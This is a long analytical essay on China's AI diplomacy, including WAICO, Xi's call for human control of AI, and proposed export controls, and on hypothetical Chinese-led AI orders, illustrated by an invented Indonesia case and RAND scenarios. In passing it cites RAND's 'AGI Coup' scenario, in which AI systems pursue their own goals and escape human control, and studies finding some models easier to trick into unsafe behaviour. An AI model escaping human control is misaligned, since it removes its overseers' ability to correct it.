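| AI "always under human control" | Chinese AI policy | None of the older concepts of world order includes it |

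Specialists paid the most attention to human control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford project's collection of comments, Rebecca Arcesati points out that this was the first known time Xi had mentioned "loss of control" as a risk of AI in particular. She is not sure he meant what Western safety researchers usually mean by it, a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. An essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal suggested to her a broader idea of control, which includes preserving people's own judgement and power.

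Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, sees a modest but real change in how Chinese leaders talk about AI safety. They used to leave it to the end of their remarks, but now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, Xi raises it earlier. Lu thinks a country seeking to lead has to address other people's fears, and does not claim to know whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

Neither specialist discusses which humans should have control. A system that obeyed Beijing perfectly would satisfy Xi's sentence even if it alarmed other governments. The protection he offers them is in his line about security, which applies the Global Security Initiative's central principle to AI. The 2023 concept paper had treated AI much more mildly. Taken literally, Xi's words would restrain China as much as any other country.

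The more likely target is the United States. In the same sentence, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a common Chinese complaint about American controls on advanced chips. He did not say how to judge when a security measure goes too far.

The line about civilizations has a similar weakness. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, points to a language model that Taiwan is building from its own government data and minority languages, using the traditional characters that the mainland has replaced. Taiwan wants to depend less on Chinese models and data. The project fits the goal of using AI to protect cultural diversity, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it.

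### The offers

Xi also promised that over the next five years China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars and help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system, MAZU. In the same period, it would develop AI cooperation centres with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American group CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.

The training offer has the same size and duration as the one in the Global Security Initiative. Spread over about 130 developing countries, 5,000 places would give each country about eight a year. That could help a small ministry but would not create an AI industry. The cooperation centres may matter more, and some have precedents. Basu mentions a China-BRICS centre that opened in Shanghai in January 2025 and another with Laos.

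Xi made all these promises on behalf of China rather than WAICO. Members have a seat on WAICO's Council, but nothing he announced gives the Council a say in who receives the training or where the centres go. Blablová thinks WAICO seems mostly to bring together AI projects that China was already pursuing with individual countries.

Two government agencies also issued plans around the time of the conference. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, published an action plan for cooperation on AI development. It includes a promise of "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South". The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates and censors the internet, published an initiative on governing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. One section is about "respecting diverse governance models".

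That phrase extends an old principle, each country's right to choose its own system, to a new technology. The principle may be hard to apply to AI agents, because they cross borders more easily than laws do. Samm Sacks of New America heard speakers in Shanghai ask whether agents from different countries will be able to work together, and which technical standards should apply. Two countries can have different privacy laws, but their agents need a common standard to do business with each other, and whoever writes that standard will influence both countries.

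### What China would keep back

At the conference Xi encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Some listeners already doubted that this would last. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China noted that training costs and the danger of misuse gave Chinese companies reasons to stop releasing their best models, but she took the speech as a sign that Xi was not ready to give up open source yet. Arcesati mentioned media reports that China might restrict access to its open models, but could not tell whether officials worried more about safety or about losing know-how.

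On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

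The rules for the hospital in Nairobi would therefore depend on how it gets its AI. It could keep running any Chinese model whose weights are already public, and subscribe to a service on a company's servers in China. But if the company wanted to install a restricted model on servers in Kenya, the controls would apply.

The draft is therefore most lenient toward the service that the supplier can switch off, and stricter on a powerful new system that the hospital might keep running after a dispute. That would suit Di's plan, but it doesn't prove that the drafters meant to create dependence. A company gives away far less know-how by letting customers query a model than by handing it over, so a government worried only about leaks might write the same rules. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse, and promised that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

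The controls are harder to reconcile with what China asks of others. In its 2025 white paper on national security, the Chinese government objected to any country holding back another's development to preserve its own lead. According to SESEC's summary, WAICO's founding agreement aims for a "non-discriminatory" environment for AI development. Chinese officials can answer that a list of 23 technologies is short. But the Biden administration made much the same argument for its chip controls, which it described as a "small yard" with a "high fence", and Beijing did not accept it.

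These are still proposals, and the final list may differ. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must already register sales of the listed technologies in advance. WAICO's members have reason to ask for easier terms, and China's answer would show how much they benefit from membership.

### What members hope to get

Member governments have talked mainly about practical benefits. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, reports that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power and wanted AI to connect countries rather than divide them. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that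 he also said WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI.

Several governments sent technology ministers instead of diplomats to sign. Ethiopia's minister of innovation signed for his country, and his ministry said membership showed its commitment to "digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister for management and innovation in public services, represented Brazil at the ceremony, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows her beside China's foreign minister.

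These accounts probably exaggerate the guests' enthusiasm, since most come from Chinese media and guests at a summit tend to be polite. The accounts are better evidence of what the guests wanted. None of these leaders is reported to have asked for Chinese rules on AI.

Chinese officials and state media also describe WAICO as a response to the exclusion of developing countries from decisions about AI. A November commentary in the state-run Economic Daily says these countries are seriously under-represented. Guterres made a similar point at the conference, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and warning against leaving AI to a handful of countries or companies. He also called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and praised Chinese open-source models.

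The complaint is fair, because the Global Partnership on AI, which SESEC compares with WAICO, rests on AI principles from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. But a seat at WAICO in Shanghai gives Kenya no influence over the American companies that still lead in AI. Its influence over Chinese companies depends on voting rules that few people outside the member governments seem to have discussed.

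### Counterweight, sales channel or both

Schaefer sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to bodies like the Global Partnership and a way of moving developing countries onto Chinese technology. She thinks it is more attractive than most of the technology organizations China has tried to found before, because many countries can't afford the best American models and dislike following rules that others wrote. She won't be convinced that it is succeeding until a broader range of countries signs. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership, so joining does not necessarily mean choosing a side.

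Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that the danger lies in routine work. An organization that trains officials, convenes governments and sets standards, he says, gradually changes what everyone regards as normal. WAICO's members could carry Chinese ideas into other bodies, so it would not have to replace them. Caster worries most about "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls its own part of the internet, because he thinks adopting it means accepting state control of information. He accepts that China's leadership is so far more an aspiration than a fact.

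Basu shares the worry but doubts that many countries will follow China completely. He wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China proposed. That claim was out of date within two months, when 28 other governments signed. He may still be right on the more important point that many developing countries take Chinese products and training while seeing value in human rights safeguards. Signing a treaty that offers access to AI doesn't show that a government has changed its mind about censorship.

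Blablová makes the most persuasive case about how influence would spread, which is that Chinese norms will spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. Basu gives the example of a Chinese language model that might censor material about the right to protest wherever people use it. On this view, WAICO is valuable to China mainly because it brings in more customers and more friendly votes at the UN. Blablová also thinks WAICO could benefit everyone. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, so if WAICO encouraged stricter testing, the many countries that use them would be safer.

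The economist Alicia García Herrero doubts that Chinese companies can afford the role Beijing has given them. If anyone can download a model, nobody can charge much for it, and fierce competition at home has already cut the companies' margins. They might run out of money before their popularity turns into lasting influence. Blablová says Chinese models have spread so widely because they are cheap and have permissive licences, and a company that needed more revenue would have to raise its prices or tighten its licences.

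## How might an AI-dominant China justify and organise its leadership?

Nobody in China has published a plan for the world order the country could build with a commanding lead in AI. Leonard (2026) observes in *A New World Order?* that Chinese thinkers tend not to set out the details of a China-led order. The fullest outside attempt to work them out is Nadège Rolland's *China's Vision for a New World Order* (2020). Rolland, of the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, pieced the vision together from speeches, party journals and scholarly articles. In March 2020 she told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that outsiders could outline it only "with some degree of informed speculation".

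An AI-dominant China could combine these ideas in at least three ways. It could supply AI to states that remain formally sovereign but come to depend on it. It could guarantee other states' security and decide what counts as a threat. Or it could put advanced AI under a world institution like the one Zhao Tingyang wants. In the table, "stated" means that the named person or text makes the point, though usually not about an AI-dominant China.

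| | Supplier order | Security order | World institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely justification | Stated by Xi: excluding poor countries from AI would be an injustice | Stated in the Global Security Initiative (GSI): no state may gain security at another's expense | Stated by Zhao: only a world system can control dangerous technology |
| Who belongs | Stated by Rolland: any state that accepts Beijing's primacy | Inferred from the GSI: any willing state outside rival alliances | Stated by Zhao: every state |
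| What China provides | Stated by Xi: training and open models. Inferred: its best model | Stated in the GSI: police training. Inferred: AI that protects networks | Inferred: most of the computing power and expertise |
| What China asks | Stated by Rolland: deference. Inferred: no sharing with rivals | Inferred: an end to defence ties that it finds threatening | Inferred: acceptance of safety rules that it did most to write |
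| Who settles disputes | Stated in official texts: the parties, by consultation | Inferred: China | Inferred from Zhao: the institution, whose experts hold a veto |
| How rules are enforced | Inferred: worse service, or none | Inferred: loss of protection and, at the limit, force | Inferred from Zhao: inspectors who can close a laboratory |
| Whether a state can leave | Inferred: yes, at a cost that grows with use | Inferred: yes, but not beyond China's reach | Inferred from Zhao: no |

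The justifications all come from published texts, but almost everything about disputes, enforcement and how members leave is inference, because those texts say little about what happens when a member disagrees with China.

### Indonesia wants both

Indonesia is a useful test because it already wants things from both China and the United States. It was a founding member of WAICO, and Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who signed for Indonesia, said that AI was becoming the next chapter of cooperation with China, according to Xinhua's *AI becomes next chapter for Indonesia-China cooperation* (2026). But Yuniar (2026), in *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*, reports that a recent trade agreement requires Indonesia to consult the United States before entering digital trade pacts that could jeopardise American interests. Analysts warned that joining WAICO could also limit Indonesia's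 access to American models.

Indonesia's forces train regularly with American forces, though the country is not an American treaty ally. It also disputes China's claims in the South China Sea, which overlap with its economic zone off the Natuna Islands.

The rest of the case is invented. China is a year ahead in AI, whereas Raschka measured it as about three months behind in December 2026. Its best model runs only on Chinese companies' servers. Indonesia wants the model for hospitals, tax offices and military networks, but also wants its forces to keep training with the Americans. Beijing worries that American officers will learn what the model can do, while Washington worries that China will see whatever Indonesia's forces enter into it.

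### A supplier among sovereign states

Rolland concluded that Chinese elites seem to have in mind "a partial, loose, and malleable hegemony". It is partial because China would have a sphere of influence rather than rule the world, though she could not tell how large the sphere would be. It is loose because China would not directly control foreign territories or governments. It is malleable because membership would not depend on geography, culture or ideology. A distant democracy could belong as easily as a neighbouring dictatorship, provided it respected the primacy of Beijing's authority and interests.

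Rolland compares this with the old tianxia, which she describes as three loose circles. The emperor's officials governed the core. The kingdoms around it kept their autonomy and acknowledged his superiority, and beyond them lived nomads whom the court mainly wanted to keep out. In the modern version, mainland China is the core, the middle circle extends through its neighbours and along the Belt and Road, and the outer circle contains the United States, the other rich democracies and the liberal institutions that the party fears. A country's deference to Beijing would place it in the middle circle. Rolland stresses that a full return of the old system is far-fetched.

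WAICO, which China founded six years later, fits this description quite well. Its members include democracies, one-party states and monarchies on several continents, and China has no evident means of controlling any of them. But the existence of such a malleable hegemony is hard to disprove, since almost any friendly relationship with Beijing could count as part of it. Stronger evidence would be partners deferring to China to their own disadvantage. Rolland gives one such example from 2017, when Greece broke with its allies by blocking a European Union statement at the UN that criticised China's human rights record. A weaker example is from 2019, when Belarus spoke for 54 countries in support of Chinese policy in Xinjiang after Britain had raised concerns on behalf of 23, because many of those 54 governments may have agreed with Beijing.

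AI would give China much more to offer in return for deference. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Beijing presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Li Yangfan of Peking University, whom Rolland cites, has described tianxia as a public good that Chinese dynasties provided to their neighbours. In his account, the neighbours gained goods and culture, and the emperor's backing helped their rulers stay in power. A government that used Chinese AI to run its police and collect its taxes might get similar help staying in power.

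The conditions China could impose on Indonesia would be limited by how much more useful its AI model was than the American alternative. If, for example, the Chinese model were worth 10 a year to Indonesia, the older American one 7, and defence ties with the United States 4, Indonesia could refuse China's terms and still have the American model and the ties, worth 11 together. The Chinese model and the ties would be worth 14, so Indonesia should accept conditions that reduce that total by less than 3. It might promise to keep the model away from American officers and to say nothing about Xinjiang. It would not give up the ties, because the Chinese model alone would be worth only 10.

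A bigger lead would change the answer. If the American model were worth only 3, refusing would leave Indonesia with 7, so it would do better to drop the ties and keep its 10. Indonesia could also end up giving in if the lead stays at a year. Once its hospitals and tax offices run on the Chinese model, having to change supplier might reduce the value of refusing by 2, to 9. Indonesia would then give in to a demand that it would have rejected before signing the contract.

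In this order, Indonesia probably gets the model for its hospitals and tax offices and keeps its American ties, at least at first. Beijing might well keep Indonesia off the military networks. If the two governments quarrelled later, they would consult as sovereign equals, but China could apply pressure without issuing a command, by delaying an update or raising a price.

An American model that was nearly as good would limit what China could ask of Indonesia, even if Indonesia never bought it. A Chinese model that Indonesia could download would have the same effect, so the supplier order requires China to keep its best model closed.

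### A guarantor that is also the judge

A company selling software can usually tolerate its customers' ties to the United States, but a state that guarantees security has more reason to object to them. Chatham House finds that Chinese commentary on the global initiatives rests on "a clear counter-US framing", and Rolland interprets a 2014 speech by Xi as the foundation for an Asia without American alliances or troops.

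Some Chinese writers have also described what a protector might provide. Wang Honggang of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, wants China to help "backward countries oppose foreign interference and infiltration" and to prevent "color changes", meaning popular uprisings like those that toppled several post-Soviet governments. The guarantee would therefore protect governments from being overthrown by uprisings, as well as protecting their countries' borders.

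AI could make such protection much more attractive. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI could help individuals and small groups to make biological and chemical weapons and to subvert whole societies. If he is right, many governments will want help from whoever has the best defensive AI. China could then justify its leadership by pointing to the attacks it had prevented, with little need to invoke Confucius or the injustice of the old order. That China would use this justification is an inference, but a fairly easy one, because the GSI already covers terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

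The word "guarantee" is harder to reconcile with Chinese policy, because a promise to protect another state is typical of alliances, which the GSI rejects. China could avoid this problem by guaranteeing the security of systems instead of territory. It might scan Indonesia's power grid and military networks for flaws, repair them, and warn of attacks, without promising to send ships. But an AI that can find a network's flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker.

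The GSI does not specify who judges which security concerns are legitimate. In practice, the state that ran the scanners would have most of the evidence, and its judgment would be hard for others to overrule. Rolland expects China to put its own security above everyone else's, partly because two Chinese scholars warned foreigners not to expect China to "swallow the bitter fruit" of damage to its interests. That warning alone is weak evidence, since officials in most great powers talk this way. The lack of any other judge is a better reason to expect China to put its own security first.

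Indonesia would find this order much less comfortable. Suppose it plans a naval exercise with the United States near the Natuna Islands. Beijing objects that American ships there make China less secure and that Indonesia's networks, which China now protects, are connected to the ships' networks. Indonesia replies that it needs the exercise because of Chinese coast guard ships. Both are security concerns, and Indonesia could even quote Xi's words in Shanghai against placing one country's security above that of others, but China would be judging a dispute to which it was a party.

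Indonesia might save part of the arrangement by separating the networks it shares with American forces from the ones China protects, and by letting Chinese engineers check the separation. If it refused, China could withdraw its protection. Indonesia would be free to leave, but China would still know where Indonesia's networks had been weak, and some of those weaknesses would probably remain.

Force would be a last resort in both these orders. In a policy brief on Rolland's work, the National Bureau of Asian Research warns that the loose hegemony could become a full one if China has the means and no rival power emerges. It says coercion is not a primary tool now, but would probably become an option as China's capabilities grew uncontested within its sphere. The brief is not about AI, but an AI-dominant China would come close to meeting both conditions for full hegemony.

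### A world institution for advanced AI

Zhao's institution would be harder to reconcile with Chinese policy than either of the others, because it would have to stand above China too. A leader in Beijing might still accept it out of fear of an AI that nobody can control, which the party journal Qiushi described in November 2026. Self-interest could be another reason. If every country agreed to stop at the present level of AI while China was a year ahead, China would keep that lead.

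The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. It made the world safer, but it also left five states with a recognised status that no other member could acquire. A freeze on AI could similarly pass Zhao's test of Confucian improvement by making every country somewhat safer, while also making the leader's advantage permanent. Zhao's justification would still be true, and other governments would find it hard to argue against.

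The institution's rules would determine whether China led it or merely belonged to it. In WAICO, a real example, Magliveras explains that the Council needs two-thirds of the members to be present and must first try for consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, it can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. If all 38 members vote, 26 can pass a decision and 13 can block one, so China has no veto. In a world institution of 193 states with the same rule, China would need 64 others to block a decision, which is more than WAICO's entire present membership.

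This is a weaker restraint than it sounds, because a government whose hospitals run on Chinese AI will think carefully before it votes to inspect a Chinese laboratory. China might also insist on a different rule. Jian Junbo of Fudan University, one of the scholars Rolland discusses, proposes a modern tianxia led by a group of countries instead of one. He accepts that the strongest might have privileges to match their power, but they would also bear the greatest obligations. In an AI institution, that could mean permanent seats for China and perhaps the United States.

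Inspection would be a problem under any voting rule. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would enforce visible differences between military and civilian AI, such as separate hardware or watermarks. Zhao could not accept a cartel as tianxia because it has outsiders, but it may be the most that China and the United States would agree to.

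Indonesia would now send its request to the institution. Its American ties would be no obstacle in principle, because the United States would also be a member. The scientific committee would ask whether the model was safe to use in a hospital, a tax office and a military network. It might approve the first two but reject the third because the model was too good at attacking other networks. If the same rule applied to everyone, the Chinese armed forces would have to stop using the model too. If they carried on, Indonesia would have given up military use of the model for nothing, and it would have no right to leave the institution.

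### China in RAND's scenarios

Published scenarios of the AI future contain surprisingly little about how an AI-dominant China might justify and organise its leadership. The best-known set comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2025) describes eight futures, chosen for their impact rather than their likelihood and tested in 26 interviews with experts. Two strengthen the United States, two strengthen its adversaries, two weaken both sides, and in two somebody halts AGI development.

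Only one scenario, "Authoritarian Advantage", has China dominant. In it, AGI suits authoritarian governments, and China spreads its influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure investment and shared computing power. This is roughly the supplier order, but it gets only a sentence or two. Most of the scenario concerns repression inside authoritarian states and an America weakened by disinformation, unemployment and its own protectionism. Pavel and colleagues do not discuss what China would ask of its customers, who would settle disputes or whether a country could leave. Their list of regions omits Southeast Asia.

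"Cold War 2" is the other future that favours American adversaries, but the two powers in it are roughly equal. Both try to lock other countries into their own AGI, so Indonesia would have two suppliers and could play them off against each other.

"The New '90s", a scenario in which the United States dominates, may be a better guide to the Indonesian case. Other countries are more than a year behind, and AI is better at attack than defence, so the American government takes direct control of its development. Washington then decides who gets access to the most advanced AGI and how to distribute the benefits. If China were in America's place, Indonesia would be asking the Chinese state for the model, and a company's wish to make a sale would matter little. This would make the supplier order more like the security order.

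"The Corked Bottle" is the closest to Zhao's institution. After a serious accident, governments sign a treaty that limits AGI and lets international monitors into data centres. China and the United States both secretly keep developing it because verification is patchy and neither trusts the other. The treaty still slows them down and keeps AGI away from smaller groups. But it does nothing to end their rivalry, and Zhao wanted his institution to do that above all.

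*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) includes an earlier scenario, "Chinese Surprise", in which Huawei, Baidu and a Beijing research institute announce a breakthrough. The scenario ends with alarm in Washington, before China has used the breakthrough. The experts consulted for the paper thought such a breakthrough highly unlikely, which may be why nobody developed the scenario further.

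But a Chinese-led order would have to survive the alarm. In RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that it is falling behind for good and may take drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. An American government in the same position might be just as frightened. CNAS advises Washington to rehearse how and when it might block a Chinese AGI project. Indonesia might therefore have to choose its supplier during a crisis, with much less time to bargain.

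### Would AI make a loose order tighter?

Distance and cost helped keep the old tianxia loose. An emperor who wanted to know what was happening in a vassal's court had to send officials, and one who wanted to govern the vassal's territory had to send an army as well. It was cheaper to accept tribute and leave the local king alone. A modern government with foreign partners has better communications but a similar problem, because it never has enough people who know the language and can read the files.

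AI could remove much of that cost. Every day, a system can analyse a foreign government's published documents and purchase records in any language, along with satellite images of its territory. It could read far more if that government ran its ministries on Chinese servers that Beijing could access. China could then notice small acts of disloyalty that it would once have missed and respond to each with a small penalty, which would tighten the order without changing any treaty.

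Automated administration could have a similar effect even if Beijing never looked at the data. Suppose Indonesia's tax offices let the model choose which companies to audit. If engineers in Shanghai changed the model for China's own reasons, it could choose different companies the next morning. Indonesian officials might not notice the change, and if they did, they would find it hard to prove.

The surveillance that China exports works differently, because the buyer usually operates it. Rolland thinks Chinese leaders would like their "algorithmic surveillance system" to have the influence abroad that the dynasties' administration once had. In "Authoritarian Advantage", such systems let rulers identify dissidents with almost perfect accuracy. This strengthens a ruler's control over the people, but not necessarily Beijing's control over the ruler. The ruler would probably need China more, since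 a ruler whose police depended on Chinese updates could lose power if the updates stopped. But a government with no opposition left to fear might need China less. In a democracy like Indonesia, the dependence could also weaken Beijing's influence, because an opposition party could campaign against the supplier and win.

Pavel and colleagues add that AGI could solve the "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates tell an autocrat only what he wants to hear. If so, Beijing would also get franker reports about its partners. They assume here that AGI is loyal and presumably truthful. In another of their scenarios, "The AGI Coup", AI systems pursue their own goals and escape human control. A government that ran an international order through AI would rely heavily on the AI being loyal and truthful.

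Partners would also have ways to resist. Indonesia could run an older open-weight model on its own computers as a reserve, split its ministries between suppliers and test each update before installing it. These measures cost money, and a poorer country might not bother until it was too late. Beijing might also prefer not to know or manage too much, because if it ran its partners' tax offices, it would be blamed for their taxes.

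### Would China still need consent?

A large enough lead would reduce China's need for other countries' consent, but more for some countries than for others. Fearon argues that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to each other even with AGI. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in reality. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect them from any network. Even a state with enormous economic and military advantages could not safely invade such a rival. If Fearon is right, China could not force the United States, Russia or India into any of these orders.

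Indonesia has no nuclear weapons and no ally obliged to use them on its behalf, so Fearon's argument gives it little protection. But it has things China would want. It is the world's largest producer of nickel and has about 280 million potential users, and its straits carry much of China's trade. Force can secure a strait or a mine, but it is an inefficient way to get people to use a product, report their illnesses to it truthfully and maintain its machines.

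AI might make some of these contributions less valuable. In "Authoritarian Advantage", Chinese robots replace low-skilled workers, so a country that mainly offered cheap labour would lose much of its bargaining power. Nickel would keep its value for longer, since robots need batteries.

Dominance would probably also change whose consent mattered. In the supplier order, China needs ministries and companies to choose its AI, and it needs their users not to rebel. Once the systems are in place, it may need the consent of only the few officials who could order their removal. Public support would matter more in Zhao's institution, but he would judge it by observing social trends, and an AI-dominant China would have the best tools to observe and change those trends.

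## Does the evidence show that China seeks hegemony?

The evidence shows that China wants a say over what its neighbours do about Taiwan and its other territorial claims, and that it wants American military power in Asia to shrink. It does not show that Chinese leaders want to lead the world in America's place, but doesn't rule it out. Two studies set out the main cases on each side. Rush Doshi finds that for more than three decades China has followed a strategy to displace the American order, while David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan find that its aims are limited and have hardly changed.

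### Doshi's three strategies

Doshi used decades of party documents, memoirs by party leaders and some leaked material. He collected the party texts in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"*. He looked for moments when leaders changed their estimate of American power, then checked whether China's military, economic and diplomatic conduct changed soon afterwards.

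Doshi found three "strategies of displacement". The first followed the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, which persuaded Chinese leaders that the United States was very strong and a threat to them. For about 20 years they quietly weakened the American position in Asia, under the slogan of hiding capabilities and biding time. The second strategy began after the 2008 financial crisis, when they started to build a regional order of their own. The third, in his account, extended this effort to the whole world after Brexit and Donald Trump's election in 2016.

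His best evidence is the weapons China bought. In the first period, the navy preferred mines, submarines and missiles to aircraft carriers. Those weapons could keep American ships away, but the navy would have needed carriers to protect Chinese trade routes. Weapons cost far more than speeches, so they are better evidence of China's priorities. But a government that only feared an American attack would have bought the same weapons.

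A more general problem is that the three strategies can explain almost any conduct, since caution can be read as biding time and assertiveness as building. *We want to know what China wants*, an article in Pearls and Irritations by Minran Liu of the University of Queensland, describes this problem. Even China's fear of containment can be taken as evidence that it has ambitions worth containing. Liu asks people who believe in those ambitions what evidence would change their minds.

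Doshi has a partial answer, because his theory predicts that China will become bolder when its leaders think America is weakening. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, finds that this mostly hasn't happened. Chinese officials have continued to believe that America is declining, but until recently the belief seems to have made them patient. They thought that time was on their side and that a declining United States could still lash out.

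### Counting what Chinese leaders say

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) uses computer-assisted analysis of about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, drawing mainly on People's Daily, the party journal Qiushi and speeches by senior officials. It examines how these texts use the expressions "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". It concludes that China is a status quo power, more concerned with its own stability than with the outside world, and that its aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited".

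*What China Doesn't Want*, a Foreign Affairs essay by Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), reports that the phrase about the rising East, which American officials often quote, had appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles. Xi referred to the United States in 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024, mostly in connection with cooperation. The three scholars also read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers and found no stated wish for China to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

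The evidence about land does not depend on whether Chinese leaders mean what they say. The Qing empire covered 13 million square kilometres at its height, and China today covers about 9.4 million. Beijing has signed treaties that accept most of this loss. In the 1960s it gave North Korea the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometres nearby, and in 1999 it settled its land border with Vietnam. Vietnam had no powerful ally by then, so the 1999 settlement is fairly good evidence that China will sometimes compromise with a weaker neighbour.

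The claim that Chinese leaders hardly mention global ambitions is less secure. Kang and colleagues cite Xi's July 2021 speech on the party's centenary, which they say mentioned foreign policy only to oppose aggression. But Xi also called for building a "human community with a shared future" in that speech. Readers such as Tobin dispute whether that counts as an ambition to lead, and a search for the word "hegemony" cannot settle the question.

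Officials also speak of China "advancing towards the center of the world stage", a process they intend to complete by 2049. The Center for Strategic Translation calls this one of the rare statements of what a fully restored China would mean for other countries. The phrase is vague and could describe a world with several major powers. Yan Xuetong was more definite in a 2021 essay, summarised by the American translation service MEMRI (2021). He wrote that China now claimed a role that "cannot be reconciled" with American hegemony, though he expected both countries to be at the core of the international order.

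Yan forecasts neither the status quo nor Chinese hegemony. Da Wei, also at Tsinghua, expects China to play an even smaller role. He said in an interview, quoted by Kuo (2025) in the podcast transcript *What Does China Want?*, that China had neither the capability nor a very strong appetite to fill the vacuum Trump was leaving. Tsang (2026) disagrees, arguing in *What the West fails to grasp about China's strategy* that Xi means to lead the world by winning over the Global South and taking Taiwan.

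### Letters to the editor

*International Security*, which published the 2025 article, printed four critical letters a year later. In *Correspondence*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) made the simplest objection, that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues had anticipated this, pointing out that Beijing teaches the same statements to its own schoolchildren. Gruffydd-Jones replied that a government may not believe what it wants its people to believe.

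Some invented numbers make the exchange easier to judge. Suppose a China with limited aims had a 95 percent chance of publishing thousands of peaceful statements, and a China with hegemonic aims had an 85 percent chance, because announcing such aims would alarm other countries. After seeing the statements, a reader who began at even odds would be about 53 percent confident that the aims are limited, and reading more articles of the same kind would hardly help.

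A commenter on Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post defending the article, wrote that Britain, America, Imperial Japan and others mostly spoke of protecting trade or resisting someone else's empire before they became hegemons themselves. The post itself argues that repeating a promise constrains the government that makes it, so a government that has told 1.4 billion people it will never seek hegemony would face some consequences for visibly doing so. That is plausible, but the consequences would be small if the same government also decided what its citizens read about the matter.

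In one of the letters in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall point out that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms. A count based on searches for the country's name misses these attacks, such as the complaint about "a certain major power" in the white paper of June 2026. Speeches that name the United States are therefore likely to be friendlier than the average speech about it, which weakens the finding about the 176.

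Chinese leaders also change their tone depending on the audience. The Japan Times (2023) reports that Xi offered reassurance on his 2015 state visit to the United States while warning his own military that fiercer competition was almost unavoidable. In January 2026, he was courting several American allies, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Party Messaging Belies International Outreach* contrasts his warm words with almost 40 People's Daily articles from two weeks of that month. This supports Doshi's preference for internal documents, but expecting a rivalry does not show that China wants to rule the world.

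The letters also include the objection that, even if China's goals have not changed, its willingness to take risks has grown with its capabilities. Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu had made a similar case in Asia Times. He wrote that China's old claims were so vast that it had little need for new ones, but that it enforced them harder under Xi. Roy thinks most neighbours fear that Beijing will gain a veto over their policies, rather than conquer them.

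Kang and colleagues published a reply to the letters, and they had already addressed some of these points. Their January 2026 article in Pearls and Irritations, *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, accepts that China "often bullies its neighbours" but denies that it wants to invade them. This does not answer Roy's point, because a veto doesn't require an invasion. Five months later, Zenobia Chan came closer to the critics in *The Defensive Aggressor* (2026). She still thinks China's goals have barely changed since 1949, but says its tools are expanding and that policies it considers defensive can look like coercion to everyone else.

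The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. Kang and colleagues have good evidence against a plan of conquest, but much less evidence against the loose hegemony that Rolland described.

### Which order?

Both studies concern how China treats "the" international order. Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard argued in *China in a World of Orders* (2019) that there is more than one. He distinguished at least eight, each covering an issue such as military affairs, trade, information or political development. China accepts some, rejects others and tolerates the rest. For instance, it strongly supports the order based on sovereignty and UN membership but gives little support to the one that promotes liberal democracy.

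This makes "revisionist" and "status quo" poor labels for a whole country. It also explains how careful scholars can reach opposite conclusions, because those who study human rights votes and those who study UN budgets will each find plenty of evidence for their view.

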